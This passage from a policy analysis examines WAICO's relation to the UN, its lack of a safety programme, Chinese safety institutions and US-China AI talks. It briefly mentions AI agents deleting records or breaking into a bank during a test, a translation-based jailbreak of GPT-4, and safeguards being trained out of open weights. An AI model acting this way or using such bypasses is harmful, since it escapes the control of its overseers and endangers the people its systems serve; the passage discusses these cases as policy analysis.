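Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin wants WAICO to become a platform for "building consensus", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Basu expects it to become one. The two sides disagree mainly about whose positions that consensus will reflect. Countries routinely coordinate before UN meetings, including the EU's 27 members and the developing countries in the Group of 77. Coordination becomes a problem for the UN if one member writes the positions and the rest sign them. The records of WAICO's Council, if it publishes any, would help outsiders tell whether this is happening.

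It will be hard to know what to credit or blame WAICO for, because China has other ways to gather the same governments. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that while delegates met at a UN conference, Chinese officials and executives were one floor below, pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. The Group of Friends of Global Governance, a Chinese-led alliance formed the year before, hosted that meeting. If countries that belong to both groups vote together in 2027, WAICO may have had little influence on their votes.

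A different worry is that WAICO will replace UN work, and the future of the Dialogue will test this. A government that wanted to steer the Dialogue would want it to continue, since a caucus needs somewhere to vote or speak. If WAICO's members instead let the Dialogue lapse after May 2027 and move discussion of its subjects to Shanghai, the UN will have lost out as critics feared, though not because WAICO acted as a caucus.

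WAICO could also hurt the UN without China steering anyone. Several experts at the Brookings discussion worried that WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica would together make governments see AI governance as a contest between two camps. A proposal for common incident reports could then fail at the UN because of who made it. The same experts described WAICO as more about "optics" than clear commitments, partly because they mistakenly thought it had few African participants. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African.

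So far WAICO has been too small and too new to help or harm the UN much. American opposition and the Dialogue's short mandate are more serious problems for the UN, and both would exist without WAICO.

### A safety purpose without a known safety programme

Three kinds of danger are discussed most often for the most capable AI systems. A person might misuse a system, for instance to attack a power grid. Its developers might lose control of it, so that it pursues something they never wanted and they can't reliably stop it. Or it might fail, as when an agent with access to a hospital's records deletes the wrong ones.

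Addressing AI's risks together is one of WAICO's four purposes. All three dangers can arise from civilian systems, which WAICO can address, but military systems are outside its remit. The draft resolution in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) sets the same limit for the Panel and the Dialogue, so the UN's new bodies don't cover military AI either.

The absence of the United States is a more serious limit. By the Panel's figures, WAICO's signatories together have at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and probably not much more than China's 15 per cent. The organisation also has no American member through which to ask OpenAI, Google or Anthropic what their unreleased models can do.

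WAICO includes one major builder of dangerous AI systems, China. In August, Chatham House reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but the two Claude models are closed. Even if WAICO contained only China and its customers, it would still cover some of the most capable models in the world and most of the best ones that people can run without supervision.

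The July conference's statement has four paragraphs on the risks of advanced AI. They call for leading companies to develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails, and for agents to have clear limits on what they can decide and some means of tracing what they did. They also call for governments to set up monitoring and early warning, and for crisis management "on a global scale" to deal with terrorists and criminals who use AI.

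This is a fairly good list, but the statement doesn't assign any of it to WAICO. Its paragraph on WAICO is about the AI divide, development and capacity. Xi told the conference that AI must always remain under human control, but his numbered promises covered training, application centres and weather warnings. RCC lists safe and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but doesn't list testing or incident reporting among its functions. The planning agency's action plan includes security governance as one of eight areas, but doesn't name WAICO. No official has announced a laboratory, a testing team, an incident database or a safety budget for the organisation.

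The closest thing to a Chinese testing programme for other countries began outside WAICO. In July, about a week before the WAICO signing, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, launched an initiative at a Geneva summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The initiative asks organisations around the world to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating large models. This is modest evidence for the division of labour that WAICO's supporters describe, with testing at the UN and training in Shanghai, but it also leaves WAICO with less of a safety role.

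The Council could still take up safety by creating a technical body that meets often. If the Panel's estimate holds, the amount of software work agents can do grows between three and eight times between yearly sessions.

### China's own safety institutions

If WAICO does take up safety, it will probably borrow from China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University. Unlike the British institute, it has no large testing staff of its own. They expect the association's influence on discussion of frontier risks, in China and elsewhere, to depend on how it handles domestic obstacles and rising geopolitical tension.

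Chinese institutions have also written non-binding frameworks that other countries could adapt. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published one for developers of the most advanced models. It sets "red lines" that a model must never cross, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In September 2025 a standards committee that works with the internet regulator issued a second version of its national AI safety framework, which includes loss of control among the risks.

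Chinese officials rank the risks differently from many Western researchers. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen ranked threats to social stability, including deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. He didn't mention human extinction. That month, China dismissed American warnings of that kind as "fearmongering".

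The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a WAICO programme on *anquan* could cover anything from testing a model for dangerous abilities to filtering political content. A course on deepfakes would help a government that faces online fraud, but it would not address the risk of loss of control over advanced AI.

Some people in the Chinese industry offer another reason for the difference. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the type of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. This is candid but not very reassuring, because a developer that is several months behind will reach the same risks several months later, and it can't take back the weights if it publishes them.

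Experts at the Brookings discussion had a more favourable view of Chinese policy. They pointed out that Chinese law already uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports. They disagreed about whether officials in Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously only after they saw proof of human-level AI, or whether American actions and new models had already begun to change the officials' minds.

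### The direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, have started to deal with these risks between themselves. In late September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend before.

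The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), agrees on the main points, but the two sides are still far apart on small things, such as what to call the technology. The White House said both had agreed on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua still called it AI.

Berkowitz writes that neither government has explained what would count as an incident or what one would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness will depend on these details. For example, an American company might find that its agent has broken into a Chinese bank during a test. If the two governments have agreed in advance that such a case counts, American officials can tell China within hours that it was an accident. If they haven't, lawyers in Washington may spend those hours arguing about whether to call, and the bank may conclude that it is under attack.

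Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

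According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump also said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account of the meeting described keeping AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had also used in Shanghai in July. It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the new dialogue.

WAICO has no known part in any of this. Berkowitz and Xinhua don't mention it in their reports of the September agreement, and the understanding on military decisions falls outside its civilian remit. WAICO would also be a poor channel for a crisis call, which has to pass between two governments within hours and often in secret. The 37 signatories other than China would have no reason to be included.

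WAICO could have a role after an AI emergency is over. If the incident involved a model that ministries in Kenya or Laos also ran, someone would have to tell them what went wrong and how to protect themselves. The US-China channel isn't designed for that, and WAICO will have contacts at those ministries. China would have to agree to share the information, even when the faulty model was Chinese.

### Could a wide body without the United States still reduce the risks?

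The best argument that it could starts from how open-weight models work. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines, so it can watch for abuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Nobody can do this for a model that people have downloaded. Much of that model's safety depends on what the developer did before publishing it, and on the thousands of organisations that run it afterwards. WAICO brings together China, which makes the best of these models, and dozens of countries that are likely to use them.

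Members could do several useful things without American help. They could refuse to let a model onto WAICO's matching platform until its developer had published the results of agreed safety tests. The Secretariat could keep a list of "fingerprints", short codes computed from each model's files that change if anyone alters the files, so that a ministry could check that its copy was genuine. This precaution is reasonable given a breach that a participant at the Brookings discussion pointed out. In the summer, OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, the American site from which much of the world downloads open models.

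Members could also test models in languages that the big laboratories neglect. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that they could often get past GPT-4's safeguards just by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. South Africa, which has millions of Zulu speakers, has signed the treaty.

A shared register of AI incidents might help the most. The Brookings participants wanted more data on how AI behaves in real use and noted that it is hard to collect. Thirty-eight governments running similar models in clinics, schools and tax offices would produce a lot of it. If a hospital in Mozambique reported that an AI agent had deleted records, a hospital in Cambodia could change its settings the same day. WAICO would need to classify incidents under a scheme that others already use, such as the OECD's, so that its reports could be compared with theirs.

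The case against concerns who would carry out these measures more than their value. China decides whether a Chinese company may publish a model and what tests it must pass first, and it can make those decisions better at home, where it has legal power over the company. Most other members have no testing staff. They could vote for a rule about safety tests, but China would need only twelve allies in a full session to defeat it. If China favoured the rule, it could impose it on its companies without WAICO.

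Misuse is even harder for WAICO to prevent. Someone who wants to attack a power grid will not go through the matching platform, because they can download a model's weights, train the safeguards out, and run the result in any country. The important tests take place before release, and the main defences afterwards are ordinary ones, such as patching software. WAICO can't recall a released model, but it could help its poorer members with patching.

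The first serious case of loss of control may well happen inside a laboratory, quite likely an American one, that is testing an unreleased system. The Brookings participants complained that outsiders can see little of what happens in these laboratories, even in countries that regulate them. The United States is not a member of WAICO, and the participants doubted that even the UN would achieve much unless the US and Chinese governments cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

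Another danger is that a safety programme could look better than it is. A ministry might put too much trust in a WAICO certificate, even though WAICO is based in the country whose companies it was assessing. Publishing the tests, so that anyone could repeat them, would remove much of this problem. Kenya belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes, of which China was not a founding member, and could ask other institutes in the network to check the results.

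The argument for WAICO is therefore strong for accidents, fairly weak for misuse and weaker still for loss of control. Accidents are also the risk its members are most likely to face first, because they will be running other people's models with few engineers. An incident register would cost little and could start with three members. Chinese companies would have to accept a public list of their products' failures, but nobody would need to inspect a Chinese laboratory.
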